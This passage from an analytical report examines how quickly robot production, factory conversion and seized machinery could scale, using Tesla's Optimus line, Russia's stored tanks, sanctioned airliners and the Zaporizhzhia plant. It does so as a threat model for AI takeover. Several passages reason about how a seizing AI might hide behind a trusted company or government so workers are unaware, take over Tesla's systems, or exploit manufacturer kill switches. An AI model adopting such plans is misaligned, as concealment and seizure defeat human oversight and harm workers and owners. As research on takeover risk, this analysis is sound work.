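Tesla is converting part of its car factory in Fremont, California, to make humanoid robots. On 28 January 2026, the City of Fremont welcomed the company's decision to replace its Model S and Model X lines there with one for its Optimus robot, in *Fremont Tesla Factory Chosen as Location for Optimus Manufacturing Line* (2026). The last of those cars left the factory on 9 May, according to EVXL's *Tesla Builds Last Model S And Model X At Fremont* (2026). Tesla then took 46 days to remove the old assembly line, according to Dnistran's *See How Tesla Tore Down The Model S Factory*.

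Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) still listed the robot line as under construction. The company announced its first robots built to production standards on 21 October, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026). That was almost nine months after the city's statement and five and a half months after the last car. This timing fits Denain and Rivière's estimate that retooling an American car plant takes six to ten months.

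Full output is much further away. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors that most of the equipment for making a million robots a year was in place but that reaching this rate would take "a year, maybe longer" (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). He is aiming for 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, but Tesla itself calls the current stage an "Early Ramp" and gives no output target (EconoTimes, 2026, *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target*).

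If the line started at 100 robots a week and grew at a constant rate to 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, it would have made about 230,000 robots by then, five times as many as all the humanoids that existed in mid-2026. But Musk's record is a reason for doubt. The news site Electrek reports that he predicted roughly 10,000 robots for 2025, missed that target entirely, and admitted in January 2026 that none were doing useful work in Tesla's factories. Tesla plans to keep 10,000 to 20,000 of the new robots for itself and have them practise tasks to produce training data, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*.

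Tesla also gave up unusually little production in the conversion. The old lines could make 100,000 cars a year, but in the year to March 2026 the company made only about 50,000 of all its lower-volume models, including the Cybertruck pickup, which it builds in Texas. Owners of a busy factory would give up far more production by converting it.

| Product | Factory | First unit finished | Full or peak output |
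|---|---|---|---|
| B-24 bombers, Ford | New | 17 months after groundbreaking | After about 3 years |
| Navy planes, GM | Converted | About 7 months after the division was founded | After more than 2 years |
| Ventilators, GM | Converted | About 1 month after the partnership began | Within 5 months |
| Optimus robots, Tesla | Converted | Almost 9 months after the announcement | Planned for about 23 months after the announcement |

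For a product as complex as a plane or a robot, converting car factories has shortened the wait for the first unit to seven to nine months. Mass production has still taken two or three years, and conversion has shortened that wait much less.

Parts explain much of the remaining delay. Musk said on an earnings call that Tesla could buy wheels, mirrors and windscreens for its electric cars from existing suppliers, but that for Optimus "there is no supply chain". Tesla makes many of the robot's parts itself. A Russian news report, *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026), says that about 10,000 components and production details still need work. It also lists the hands and the limited supply of Chinese rare-earth magnets for the motors as unsolved problems.

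### A billion robots a year

Carl Shulman made the best-known estimate of how many robots the whole car industry could make, in Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, the first part of the interview quoted earlier. He notes that companies make hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year, but more than 60 million cars. He says that if the car industry made the same weight of robots as it now makes of cars, it could produce a billion human-sized robots a year, and that an industry ten times as large could make ten billion.

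Shulman expects people to do the AI's manual work at first, because robot hands are scarce. He thinks robots could be doing more physical work than all of humanity in less than a year, and that their number would then double every few months.

The writer Benjamin Todd makes a similar calculation in *How quickly could robots scale up?* The world makes about 90 million cars a year, which weigh 135 billion kilograms in total at 1,500 kilograms each. He assumes that converted factories could produce half that weight in robots, at 80 kilograms per robot. That gives 844 million robots a year. He rounds this to a billion and thinks the industry might reach it in under five years.

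Shulman starts with a third fewer cars than Todd but doesn't halve the weight. With Todd's other assumptions, 60 million cars would give about 560 million robots. The two estimates agree because their differences nearly cancel out, so their agreement adds little confidence.

Some of Todd's assumptions hold up well. The industry now makes slightly more vehicles than he assumes. People would still want some new cars, but converting only half the factories would still yield 422 million robots a year, a small difference for an estimate this rough. Todd's figures imply 9.4 robots for each car given up, and Tesla's plan implies ten. Tesla's plan is more conservative by weight, because a Model S weighs over two tonnes. A million 80-kilogram robots would weigh a little under 40% as much as 100,000 of those cars.

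But Tesla's ratio is only a plan, and weight is a poor guide to how hard a robot is to build. Much of a car's weight is body panels, glass, seats and an engine or battery, while much of a humanoid's weight is motors and gears, with far more joints per kilogram. Todd's 844 million robots, for example, would need about 1,700 times as many of the larger joint reducers as manufacturers now make.

| Part | Assumed need per robot | Need for 844 million robots | Compared with current world output |
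|---|---|---|---|
| Larger reducers | 10 | 8.4 billion | About 1,700 times |
| Magnets for the motors | 2 kg | 1.7 million tonnes | Several times |
| AI chips | A tenth of an H100 | 84 million H100-equivalents | Six times the 2025 sales |
| Batteries | 2.3 kWh | 1.9 billion kWh | Roughly equal |

The battery size is Tesla's figure for an early Optimus, while the magnet and chip needs are guesses. If robots could do most of their computing in data centres, they would need smaller chips but would depend on a fast connection.

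Converted car factories would help most with batteries. If 20 million electric cars and plug-in hybrids a year have batteries of 50 kilowatt-hours on average, not making those cars would free enough cells for about 430 million robots, at roughly 2.3 kilowatt-hours each. One reader of Todd's estimate suggested that a billion robots would take ten times the world's lithium output, which looks much too high for batteries this small.

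Car companies also cut gears for automatic gearboxes, which usually contain several sets of planetary gears, the same basic arrangement as in most of a humanoid's larger reducers. If half of all new vehicles have three sets each, that is about 145 million sets a year, enough for 24 million robots at six per robot. This is almost 50 times what today's reducer makers could supply, but only 3% of Todd's total. Robot joints need gears with much less play than those in a car's gearbox, so the factories would have to change their machines and tighten their quality checks. Even then, they would not be making the cycloidal reducers that the robots also need.

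Another reader, whose comment Todd added to his page, thinks materials and parts are the main obstacle, since large factories stop when one component doesn't arrive. The reader compares humanoids to surgical robots and chip-making machines, which workers largely build by hand, and expects the move from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years. Given Tesla's first production robots, 20 years seems too long an estimate for starting production, but the company's trouble with hands and magnets supports the rest of the objection.

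Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the writers of AI 2027, disagrees because he thinks cars and humanoids need similar batteries, electronics, motors and sensors, made to similar tolerances. Making robots also doesn't require some of the expensive equipment used for cars, such as the giant presses that cast large parts of the body. He has in mind a basic robot that could replace factory and construction workers, even if it wore out after a year and worked more slowly than a person. Such a robot would be much easier to mass-produce than one as good as a human, but factories would have to keep replacing it.

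### How fast output could grow

Todd notes that without car factories, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years if output doubled every year. Kokotajlo guesses that it would take about five years if people treated robots as the key to winning a war, which would require output to grow tenfold every year. He cites American combat aircraft as a precedent, whose output he thought had grown tenfold in the first one or two years and then roughly doubled each year.

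That precedent, as he describes it, gives a much smaller number. Ten times 10,000 is 100,000 a year, and doubling that every year for the remaining three or four years gives 0.8 to 1.6 million, about a thousandth of a billion.

American factories made about 2,100 military aircraft in 1939, 19,400 in 1941 and 96,000 in 1944, a 45-fold increase in five years. Their total weight grew even more because the average plane got heavier. If humanoid robot output grew 45-fold from the roughly 60,000 that Smart Analytics Global expects for 2026, it would reach 2.7 million a year in 2031. That is close to the 1.5 to 3 million that Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable by the end of 2030.

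Todd noted that wartime industry did not quite grow tenfold every year. He expects working robots eventually to cost under $1 an hour to run, which would make demand for them enormous. High profits might persuade companies to convert without a government order, though he suspects that incentives and coordination were stronger during the war.

Kokotajlo guesses that output could reach a billion a year within about a year if superintelligent AI were in charge and governments waived the usual rules. Todd thinks such an AI might make the expansion two to ten times faster than past ones. A better planner could have shortened some wartime delays, such as redrawing the bomber's plans or deciding which tools to order, but others came from making steel dies, moving heavy machines and training thousands of people. At five times the speed, Tesla would have cleared its old line in nine days, which might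 be possible with more crews and cranes. Tesla would also need thousands of working parts, and each supplier would have to speed up by about as much.

Forethought uses the value of factories to estimate how quickly they could reproduce themselves. American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, so they could in principle reproduce their own equipment in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this by a factor of two to four. In a second calculation, a robot costing $100,000 does the work of six people each earning $40,000 a year, so it pays for itself in five months. Including the cost of rapid factory construction raises the payback time to between one and two years, and savings on human planning bring it back down to about one.

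Forethought's one-year doubling time rests on these two calculations, though an appendix to the same note gives a more cautious estimate, that the first doublings would take a few years. The first calculation treats every dollar of factory output as interchangeable, so a dollar's worth of biscuits counts as much as a dollar's worth of gears, although a biscuit factory can't make gears without new machines. The estimate is therefore most believable for a balanced industry that already makes every part it needs. During a conversion, the parts in shortest supply would limit how fast production could grow.

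Shulman's estimate that robots could outwork humanity in less than a year looks too short for the same reason. A robot working around the clock would put in as many hours as four people working forty-hour weeks, so matching eight billion such workers would require about two billion robots. Even if the car industry made a billion a year from the first day, production would take two years. Faster or stronger robots would shorten this, but past factory conversions haven't reached full output on their first day.

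### The workers

Conversion also needs people who know the factory. Denain and Rivière's figure is 40,000 to 120,000 workers for ten million humanoids a year. If that ratio held at any scale, running the plants for 844 million a year would take 3.4 to 10 million people. Roughly that many people now work in car factories, so there might be enough if nearly all were willing to switch, but the plants' suppliers would need many more.

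The people who converted American factories in 1942 were well paid and wanted to win the war, but Willow Run still struggled to keep its staff. An AI that openly seized a car factory could expect workers to strike, sabotage the plant or leave. It might do better by acting through a company or government that people trusted, so that most workers wouldn't know they were working for an AI. Workers in Fremont are already building a robot line for ordinary wages. If the line works, an AI that took control of Tesla's systems in 2028 would not have to convert a factory.

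Without willing people, the AI would need robots to install the machines, carry parts and fix breakdowns before the factory had made any robots of its own. Too few capable robots exist for more than a small plant, so the AI would have to start small and wait through several rounds of growth.

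## Russia's stored Soviet armour

Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 with about 3,000 tanks in service and more than twice as many in storage. By mid-2026 it had lost about 4,400 and built perhaps 1,000, so at that rate of loss it would have run out without the stored tanks. Outsiders could track the stored tanks in satellite images as Russia used them up, which makes this the best-measured recent case of an army relying on old equipment.

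### How analysts count the tanks

Most of the stored tanks stand outdoors in rows, so analysts can count them in commercial satellite images. The most widely quoted counts come from an analyst who publishes under the name Jompy. Defence Blog's *Satellite imagery suggests Russia’s tank reserve is nearly gone* (2026) explains how Jompy also judges the tanks' condition. If a tank has stayed in place for two years while Russia sent the tanks around it to the front, something is probably wrong with it.

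Images don't show whether an engine works, and they miss anything inside a building, so estimates of the starting stock vary. Euromaidan Press' *Russia has drained 72% of its Cold War tank reserve* (2026) gives 7,342 stored tanks at 22 sites, based on Jompy's work. Jompy's own article, which JL (2026) reposted as *The War In Ukraine Is the Last In Which Soviet Armor Will Fight*, lists 7,216 by type and mentions estimates of up to 8,500.

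Later counts also differ, partly because analysts don't get new images of every base at once. In October 2025, Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s last 2,500 tanks are in very sorry shape* (2025) gave Jompy's total as 2,478. The Russian news site Holod had given it as 2,887 two days earlier, perhaps from an older set of images. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research institute, put the remaining stock at about 2,100 in early 2026, according to www1.ru's *Number of T-90M "Proryv" Tanks in Russian Service Named* (2026). That is almost the same as Jompy's June figure, although the two estimates may not be independent.

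| Date | Tanks in storage | Removed since the previous count | Pace per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | 7,342 | | |
| Late 2024 | 3,345 | 3,997 | about 1,400 |
| October 2025 | 2,478 | 867 | about 1,000 |
| June 2026 | 2,088 | 390 | about 600 |

Russia also had about 20,000 stored infantry fighting vehicles (which carry soldiers and have a cannon) and armoured personnel carriers (which mainly transport soldiers). According to Holod, 36% of the fighting vehicles and 45% of the personnel carriers were left by October 2025. Only 16% of the remaining fighting vehicles were in "decent" or even "poor" condition.

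### How many deliveries were new

Two volunteer projects, Oryx and WarSpotting, count lost Russian tanks from photos and videos of each one. By June 2026 WarSpotting had found 3,704 and Oryx about 4,400. The Insider's *Disarmed forces* warns that such lists can include decoys and tanks that were later repaired, and that they omit losses nobody photographed or filmed.

WarSpotting lists 1,304 Russian tanks lost in 2022, half of them before July. IISS estimated losses of 1,120 for 2023, as the South China Morning Post reported, and 1,400 for 2024, according to The Lowdown Blog's *Negotiations Effect?* (2025). Losses then dropped sharply. Oryx's total was 4,030 on 1 June 2025, according to the U.S. Army's *Historical Armor Losses*, and Russia lost only about one tank a day over the next year.

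| Period | Tanks lost | Tanks delivered | Newly built among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 1,300 | no estimate | 60 to 70 |
| 2023 | about 1,120 | 1,000 to 1,500 | 200 at most |
| 2024 | about 1,400 | over 1,500 | 28 to 250 |
| June 2025 to June 2026 | about 350 | no estimate | 150 to 250 |

So at least four out of five tanks delivered in 2023 were old ones that Russia had repaired or modernised. The range for 2024 is wide because analysts disagree about what counts as new. The only tank Russia still builds from scratch is the T-90M, and The Insider estimates that it builds 250 a year. But an IISS analyst thought most T-90Ms were upgrades of older T-90s and that Russia might build only 28 new ones in 2024, according to Books, Bikes, Boomsticks (2024), a blog that quotes The Economist.

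The estimates for 2025 are closer together. Janes' *Russia regenerates its tank force* (2025) estimates 150 to 200 tanks, and Trench Art's *Russia Builds Hundreds of New T-90M Tanks* reports more than 200, up from 70 in 2022. Jompy estimates that Russia built roughly 1,200 to 1,550 new armoured vehicles of all kinds in 2025 and refurbished 2,000 to 3,000.

At the 2022 rate of about 70 new tanks a year, the stored tanks equalled 105 years of production. This is the highest ratio of any kind of hardware considered so far, because the Soviet Union built tanks for a world war and Russia had almost stopped making them.

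### The best tanks left first

The counts by type show which tanks Russia took from storage. Higher numbers in the names generally mean newer designs, so a T-90 is much newer than a T-55.

| Type | Stored before the war | Left in June 2026 | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-90 | 112 | 0 | 100% |
| T-80B/BV | 1,486 | 52 | 97% |
| T-72B | 1,478 | 163 | 89% |
| T-72A and similar | 1,218 | 414 | 66% |
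| T-54/55 | 313 | 122 | 61% |
| T-80U/UD | 193 | 82 | 58% |
| T-62 | 1,822 | 775 | 57% |
| T-64 | 594 | 440 | 26% |

In 2022 depot staff picked the most modern tanks and the ones easiest to fix. Late that year T-62s from the 1960s and 1970s began to appear at the front, at first only to hold defensive lines. T-54s and T-55s, whose design dates from just after the Second World War, followed in 2023. Russia took few T-64s out of storage because it lacks the parts and knowledge to repair them, as their factory was in Ukraine.

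The order in which Russia took tanks out of storage depended partly on their age and partly on which repair plants had room. Most of the T-72As stayed in storage until after the much older T-62s had gone to the front. Some plants specialise in one type, and one in Chita works mainly on T-62s. The plant that modernises T-72s had plenty of better T-72Bs to work on, but by February 2026 it was receiving T-72As, 452 of them according to Litnarovych in *Russia Just Started Tapping the T-72 Tank Stockpile*.

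Tanks restored later also needed more parts. The Insider reported that by early 2025, restoring one of the remaining vehicles took parts from two or three others. Of the 2,088 tanks left in June 2026, Jompy thought only about 851 were worth restoring, most of them obsolete.

It is less clear that the army as a whole got worse. Jompy thinks its average quality has fallen considerably, but Janes estimates that modernised T-72s and T-80s and the T-90M now make up 65 to 70% of the fleet, up from about half before the war. That share depends heavily on the number of T-72B3s, which Janes puts at 1,100 and IISS, according to www1.ru, at only about 470. Jompy also points out that a cheap T-62 can be just as useful as a T-90M for carrying infantry forward when drones are likely to destroy either one.

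### Old tanks still needed factories

Russia's stored tanks equalled more than a century of new production, but it could use them only as fast as its plants could repair them. After decades in the open, often in Siberia, a stored tank usually needed weeks of work in a repair plant before it could fight. The IISS figures for 2023 and 2024, minus the newly built tanks, suggest that Russia could return very roughly 1,300 old tanks to service a year. At that pace, repairing all 7,342 would have taken between five and six years, if every one had been repairable.

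By June 2026 almost all of the good T-80 tanks had left the depots, but 203 were still waiting outside the plant in Omsk that modernises them, down from 253 three months earlier. The Lowdown Blog (2026) reports that the plant finishes about 15 a month, so the last tank in the queue would wait about a year.

When the stored T-80s are gone, the plant must build new ones or switch to something else. In the Lowdown Blog's view, Russia has lost the ability to make the tank's gas-turbine engine, but Janes reports that a factory in Kaluga resumed production of one in 2023. Even with engines, building new hulls would require extensive retooling and months of disruption, according to UNITED24 Media.

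Artillery is an even clearer example of stored equipment that Russian industry couldn't return to service. By Holod's figures, Russia still had more than 9,000 stored artillery pieces in October 2025, though analysts had not checked most of the depots since 2024. Gun barrels wear out with firing, and The Insider reports that Russia struggles to make new ones and has given up on reactivating some types of gun.

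By a rough calculation, about 3,860 stored tanks have reached the Russian army. Russia started with 3,000 tanks, lost 4,400 and built about 1,000, so the rest of the 3,460 that IISS counted in early 2026 must have come from storage. The 3,860 are about three-quarters of the 5,254 tanks that left the depots and just over half of the original stock. The other tanks that left the depots were probably waiting at factories or had supplied parts, and some may have been lost without anyone filming them. The result could easily be off by several hundred, since estimates of the starting fleet alone range from 2,700 to 3,300.

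Euromaidan Press (2026) calculates that Russia could soon have around 4,700 tanks, but this assumes every recoverable tank that left storage will return to service. *Russia Has More Armored Vehicles Now Than In 2022* (Trench Art) reports another analyst's finding that the number of tanks has fallen slightly since 2022, although the total number of armoured vehicles has risen.

### Forecasts that Russia would run out

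In February 2025, IISS forecast that Russia would not have enough tanks for effective offensives beyond early 2026 if it kept fighting and losing tanks at its 2024 rate (European Security & Defence, 2025). Around the same time, the military analyst Andriy Tarasenko told The Insider that Russia might run out of repairable equipment within 12 to 18 months unless it built far more new vehicles.

Tarasenko was nearly right about the stock. After about 16 months, few good tanks were left in storage. But by the IISS count, the Russian army had more tanks in early 2026 than before the war. The IISS forecast depended on Russia continuing to lose tanks at the 2024 rate, and losses slowed. Drones made groups of tanks easy to find and destroy, so Russian commanders switched to small groups of infantry and kept most of their armour back.

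Satellite images are strong evidence against some commentators' view that Russia's tank losses fell because it had no tanks left. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) describes a Ukrainian report from that summer, before the images, claiming that the tanks "simply no longer exist". The depot at Buy, north-east of Moscow, held more than 760 tanks at the start of the war and later only 102. In October 2026 an analyst who publishes as Covert Cabal found 57 T-90Ms there, with about 90% confidence, according to UA.News' *Russia has begun returning tanks to rear storage bases*. Russia had put about three months' output into storage instead of sending it to the front.

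Other depots are filling up too. About 78 modernised T-72s and more than 100 infantry fighting vehicles have arrived at a base in the Altai region of Siberia since June 2026, according to the Russian-language report *В 500 километрах от Латвии* (bb.lv, 2026). *Russia Is Stockpiling Armored Vehicles* (Axe, 2026) reports that by December the same base held up to 300 more vehicles than in September 2025. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, calls the replenishment modest because most of the vehicles are repaired or modernised old ones, according to the Ukrainian news site OBOZ.UA.

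Forecasts still depend heavily on how Russia fights. Defence Blog writes that losses at the current rate could use up the 851 usable tanks within months. At one loss a day, they would last more than two years. Russia would take the last of them out of storage in late 2027 at the recent pace of about 600 removals a year, or by early 2027 at the 2022 to 2024 pace.

After that, Russia will depend on new tanks. The Kiel Institute, a German economic research institute, expects Russia to produce about 350 modern tanks a year after 2026, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia increases weapon and equipment production, no slowdown expected*. Frontelligence Insight (2025) obtained Russian documents with plans for 1,118 from 2027 to 2029, or about 370 a year. Either rate would roughly replace losses of one tank a day, but only a quarter of the tanks lost in 2024.

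### What an AI would not have

A stockpile gives its owner a large supply early on, but the quality of the remaining equipment falls and the stock eventually runs out. Its value depends on whether the contest ends before then. Russia's stock lasted more than four years, and Russia did not win the war in that time, but without the stock it would probably have lost its ability to attack much sooner.

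An AI that seized other people's machines would be in a much worse position than Russia. Russia owned its tanks, so nobody could lock it out of them. It already had mechanics and repair plants for most of the tank types, and Ukraine couldn't stop the work in the years it took. Even with these advantages, only about half of the stored tanks reached the army. The tanks also did the job they were built for, whereas an AI would often need machines to do something new.

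Most of these tanks have no data connection that software could use to take them over, and each needs a crew of three or four. Crews are a problem even for Russia. According to OBOZ.UA, the Institute for the Study of War thinks the refilled depots won't seriously threaten Russia's neighbours until Russia trains new crews, which would require large-scale mobilisation or much less fighting in Ukraine.

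The comparison fits better if an AI controls or persuades a government, as in some of the takeover scenarios. It would then have that government's depots, soldiers and mechanics, but would also have to wait for the same repair plants.

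## Keeping seized machines running

During the same war, Russia also seized several hundred foreign airliners, some Ukrainian farm machines and Europe's largest nuclear power station. The manufacturers and owners had good reason not to help keep them running, as they would if a misaligned AI seized their machines. How long the machines kept working gives a rough idea of d, the yearly loss rate in the formula for comparing old machines with new ones.

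### Airliners without their makers

Russian airlines had 515 leased foreign planes when the full-scale invasion began in February 2022, according to Meduza's *Russia moves to let airlines keep flying foreign-leased planes they never returned* (2026). The European Union banned supplying Russia with planes or with parts, maintenance and insurance for them, and the leasing companies demanded their planes back. In March the Russian government allowed airlines to keep them. Foreign authorities seized some, and airlines returned or bought others, which left 407. By 2025 the airlines had settled the owners' claims on 204 of these. The Transport Ministry wants to extend the permission until the end of 2028.

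Legal ownership made little difference to whether the planes Russia seized kept flying. Registering a plane in two countries at once breaks international aviation law, but the UN's aviation agency cannot force Russia to return planes, according to the Ukrainian news site Glavcom's *Російський авіапарк розвалюється* (2026). In June 2025 a London judge ruled that the owners had lost their aircraft and could claim on their war-risk insurance, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurers Must Pay Up for Jets Seized by Russia, UK Judge Rules* (2025). The case covered 147 aircraft and 16 engines insured for a total of about $4.7 billion, the Law Society of Ireland's *AerCap's $1 billion award in insurance case* (2025) reports.

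Some aviation experts had expected Russian air travel to collapse within two weeks, according to DW's *Sanctions* (2022). A year into the war, airlines were still operating 467 Airbus and Boeing jets, down from 544 before it, according to Philip's *Russian airlines continue operating Western-made fleet by moving components from old aircrafts* (2023). Foreign seizures explain part of this 14% drop.

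In June 2026 the Russian newspaper Kommersant found that 130 of the 673 planes at Russia's 11 largest airlines were out of service, according to Meduza's *Nearly 20% of Russian airline fleets grounded this summer* (2026). That is 19%, compared with about 10% in a normal summer, so around 60 more planes than usual were idle. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN gives Kommersant's figures for several airlines in *У росіян "став" кожен п’ятий авіалайнер* (2026).

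| Airline | Out of service | Fleet | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pobeda (part of the Aeroflot group) | 0 | 42 | 0% |
| Aeroflot group | 37 | 349 | 11% |
| Utair | 9 | 59 | 15% |
| Ural Airlines | 10 | 51 | 20% |
| S7 | 33 | 104 | 32% |
| Nordwind | 12 | 27 | 44% |

Taking parts from stored planes helps explain why the losses were so small. Russian airlines had reportedly started doing this by July 2022, and the aviation authority officially allowed it at the end of that year, according to Oliver Wyman's *Ukraine Sanctions Stifle Russia’s Commercial Aviation*.

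Suppose that each plane has ten kinds of parts that each fail at a rate of 5% a year and engines that fail at 13%, and nobody can buy spares. If every plane has to keep its own parts, any failure stops it, so the rates add up to 63% and almost half the planes are idle after a year. If mechanics can move parts between planes, the idle planes supply spares for everything except engines, the scarcest part. The fleet then shrinks only as fast as its engines fail, and 12% of the planes are idle after a year.

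Taking parts from some planes to repair others works only if they use the same parts. Pobeda flies only Boeing 737s and had all 42 in service. Nordwind had four Boeing 777s and five Airbus A330s, and three of each were out of service. Pobeda also belongs to a state-controlled group that may find it easier to get parts. Still, an AI that seized 10,000 identical robots could probably keep some of them working much longer than if it seized ten robots of each of a thousand types.

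For Russia's airlines, the scarcest part is the engine, and the newest planes have the most trouble. By November 2024, half of Russia's 66 A320neo and A321neo jets were out of service, according to Meduza's *Unable to service engines due to sanctions* (2024). The airline S7 had about 39 of the 66, which were three to seven years old. UNIAN lists 32 of S7's as idle in June 2026, so only seven were flying if it still had 39. Most of Russia's other neo jets have engines from a different maker that cause fewer problems. Sanctions are only part of S7's trouble, since airlines in other countries also had to ground hundreds of neo jets after the engine maker, Pratt & Whitney, found flaws in some parts.

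If 90% of a fleet is normally available, S7 has lost its neo jets at a rate of roughly d = 0.37 a year since the sanctions began. The same calculation for all 11 airlines gives 0.025, which is too low because it leaves out scrapped planes. The rate for long-haul planes is somewhere in between. Fewer than 60 of Russia's 93 foreign-made wide-body planes were working in February 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Sanctions Ground Over a Third of Russia’s Long-Haul Passenger Planes*.

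Smuggling has helped at least as much as cannibalisation. The Finnish broadcaster Yle found that Russia had imported at least €1 billion worth of Airbus and Boeing parts through a network of 360 companies (The Moscow Times, *Russia Has Imported 1Bln Euros in Sanctioned Aircraft Parts Since 2022*, 2025). Russia received about 4,000 shipments between February 2022 and September 2024, a third of them from the United Arab Emirates (Air Data News, *Russia reportedly received €1 billion in spare parts for Boeing and Airbus*). Others went through India (Matthews, Joyner and colleagues, *Boeing and Airbus shipments passed on to Russia via India, despite sanctions*, 2025).

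Yle's total comes to about €800,000 per plane a year across 467 jets. Reuters' earlier count was much higher, at $1.2 billion in the 14 months to June 2023, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian airlines continue to import Western spare parts for aircraft maintenance* (2023). That would be about $2.2 million per plane a year.

Russia could do this only because factories in other countries kept making the parts and traders were willing to sell them. Its own industry delivered one of the 15 airliners planned for 2025, according to *Russia's aviation industry has no replacement for Western aircraft*, from Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service. In October 2026, Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* reported that Russia wanted Vietnamese planes with crews and maintenance included. Vietnam's main airline flies only Airbus and Boeing jets, so agreeing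 would expose it to American sanctions. Ethiopia had already refused a similar request, according to Glavcom.

Planes also need fuel. Glavcom reports that at least 26 large Russian airports have limited refuelling since Ukrainian drones hit refineries. Even a plane in perfect condition may therefore not be able to fly as often as its airline wants.

Forecasts of how fast Russia's airline fleet would shrink have mostly been too pessimistic. In October 2025 Ukrainian intelligence said it could shrink by more than half by 2026, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russian aviation near collapse as spare parts run out* (2025). The same report describes a contract to give Aeroflot eight Boeings for dismantling, which is a sign of real shortage. But eight months later four-fifths of the planes at the largest airlines were still in service. Russia's own aviation chief gave a worst case of 339 aircraft lost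 in five years, but most of those are old Soviet planes and only 109 are foreign-made.

Flying in Russia has probably become more dangerous, though. Russian airlines had more than 800 equipment malfunctions that led to cancelled flights or emergency landings in the first eleven months of 2025, about four times as many as a year earlier, according to The Moscow Times' *Incidents Involving Russian Airliners Quadruple in 2025* (2025). The numbers come from a monitoring channel, so better reporting could explain some of the rise. In January 2026 a Boeing 757 with 245 people on board made an emergency landing in Hanoi after an engine failed. Ural Airlines plans to keep its A320s flying beyond 96,000 hours after work at a centre that Airbus hasn't certified, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russian airlines face mounting risk after five engine breakdowns*.

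Russia's deadliest plane crash of 2025, which killed 48 people, is weak evidence about seized Western jets, because the plane was Soviet-built, dated from 1976, and investigators think the crew probably made a mistake. An AI that used planes only for cargo might accept more risk than an airline does and so keep worn planes flying longer, but each crash would destroy both the plane and the parts it could have supplied to others.

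### Farm machines with a remote lock

In spring 2022 Russian soldiers took 27 farm machines worth almost $5 million from a dealer in the occupied city of Melitopol, a Ukrainian businessman told CNN. Lorries carried some of them more than 1,100 kilometres to Chechnya. The machines had satellite positioning, so people in Ukraine could track them. When the thieves tried to start the combine harvesters, which cost about $300,000 each, they found that someone had locked them remotely.

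The story that the harvesters were locked remotely within weeks comes mainly from one person, but manufacturers do sell machines that can be locked this way. The makers of Russia's airliners could withhold parts and repairs, but they had no similar way to stop a working plane.

A lock may only delay a determined thief. The same businessman said the thieves seemed to have found specialists who were trying to bypass the lock, and that they could always sell the harvesters for parts. American farmers had for years used unofficial software from Eastern Europe to repair tractors that the manufacturer had locked. In August 2022, a security researcher showed at a conference in Las Vegas that he could take full control of a John Deere tractor's console, although he needed physical access to it. Machines are therefore much harder to protect from someone who physically holds them than from an intruder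 who can only reach them over a network.

How well a lock works also depends on what happens when a machine loses its connection. Some machines run until they receive a command to stop, so they keep working without a signal. Others need regular permission from the manufacturer and stop if it doesn't arrive. The second design would protect better against theft, but it would leave a farmer without a harvester during a long network failure.

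Most AI chips lack such locks. In 2025 members of the US Congress proposed a law requiring exported chips to verify their location, mainly to prevent smuggling. Nvidia replied that its chips have no kill switches and shouldn't have any, because hackers could misuse them. A kill switch would let people disable chips in a hidden cluster, but an AI that broke into Nvidia's systems could also use it to disable everyone else's.

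Whoever controls the manufacturer's computers can lock the machines. If an AI had gained control of the harvesters this way, the farmers would have been locked out, as the thieves were. But the farmers could still have repaired, rewired or dismantled the machines in their own yards, which an AI without robots couldn't have done.

### A nuclear plant and its staff

Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant on 4 March 2022. Its six reactors could produce 5.7 GW and had supplied about a fifth of Ukraine's electricity before the war. Many of the plant's roughly 11,000 workers stayed, and for six months Ukrainian engineers kept producing electricity for Ukraine while Russian soldiers guarded the site.

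The fighting repeatedly damaged the power lines that connect the plant to the grid. In early September 2022 the last working reactor was producing electricity only for the plant itself. Staff shut it down on 11 September, and by the end of 2025 none of the six reactors had supplied the grid again.

In October 2022 Russia declared the plant its property and pressed the staff to sign contracts with a new Russian operator. Days earlier, Russian forces had detained the plant's director for three days. From February 2024 the operator barred workers who hadn't signed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, reported that month that the plant had 4,500 employees, about 40% of its prewar number.

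Lack of staff is only one of several reasons the plant hasn't restarted, and it didn't cause the shutdown. The destruction of the Kakhovka dam in June 2023 drained the reservoir that supplied the plant's cooling water, and nobody could safely run a reactor with so few power lines left. Some reactors also contain fuel made by the American company Westinghouse, and Russian engineers know that fuel less well than Russian fuel.

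The contracts still show that Russia's state nuclear company needed the people who already worked at the plant, even though the reactors are a Soviet design and the company has more experience with this type than anyone else. Lee's argument about the unwritten knowledge of chip-factory staff seems to apply to nuclear plants, even when the new owner has built dozens of them.

A seized machine can also become a burden. Nuclear fuel gives off heat for years after a shutdown, so staff have to keep pumping water past it. The pumps need electricity, and by October 2025 the Zaporizhzhia plant had lost all outside power ten times. The longest outage lasted a month, during which diesel generators ran the pumps. Russia had to keep supplying the plant with diesel, water and trained staff, though it sent no electricity to the grid.

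An AI could choose which kind of power station to seize. A solar farm can produce electricity for months without anyone on site, and gas plants need far fewer people than nuclear ones. All the world's operating AI chips drew about 18 GW at the end of 2025. At the pre-war staffing of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, about two people per megawatt, power stations supplying that much would have needed some 35,000 workers. Most of the people an AI depends on therefore do something else, such as making chips, mining copper or producing spare parts.

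### Cotra's forecast and Lee's reply

In her January 2026 essay, Cotra counts AI as self-sufficient only if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. She thinks AI will probably meet this definition by early 2036 and might do so within five years.

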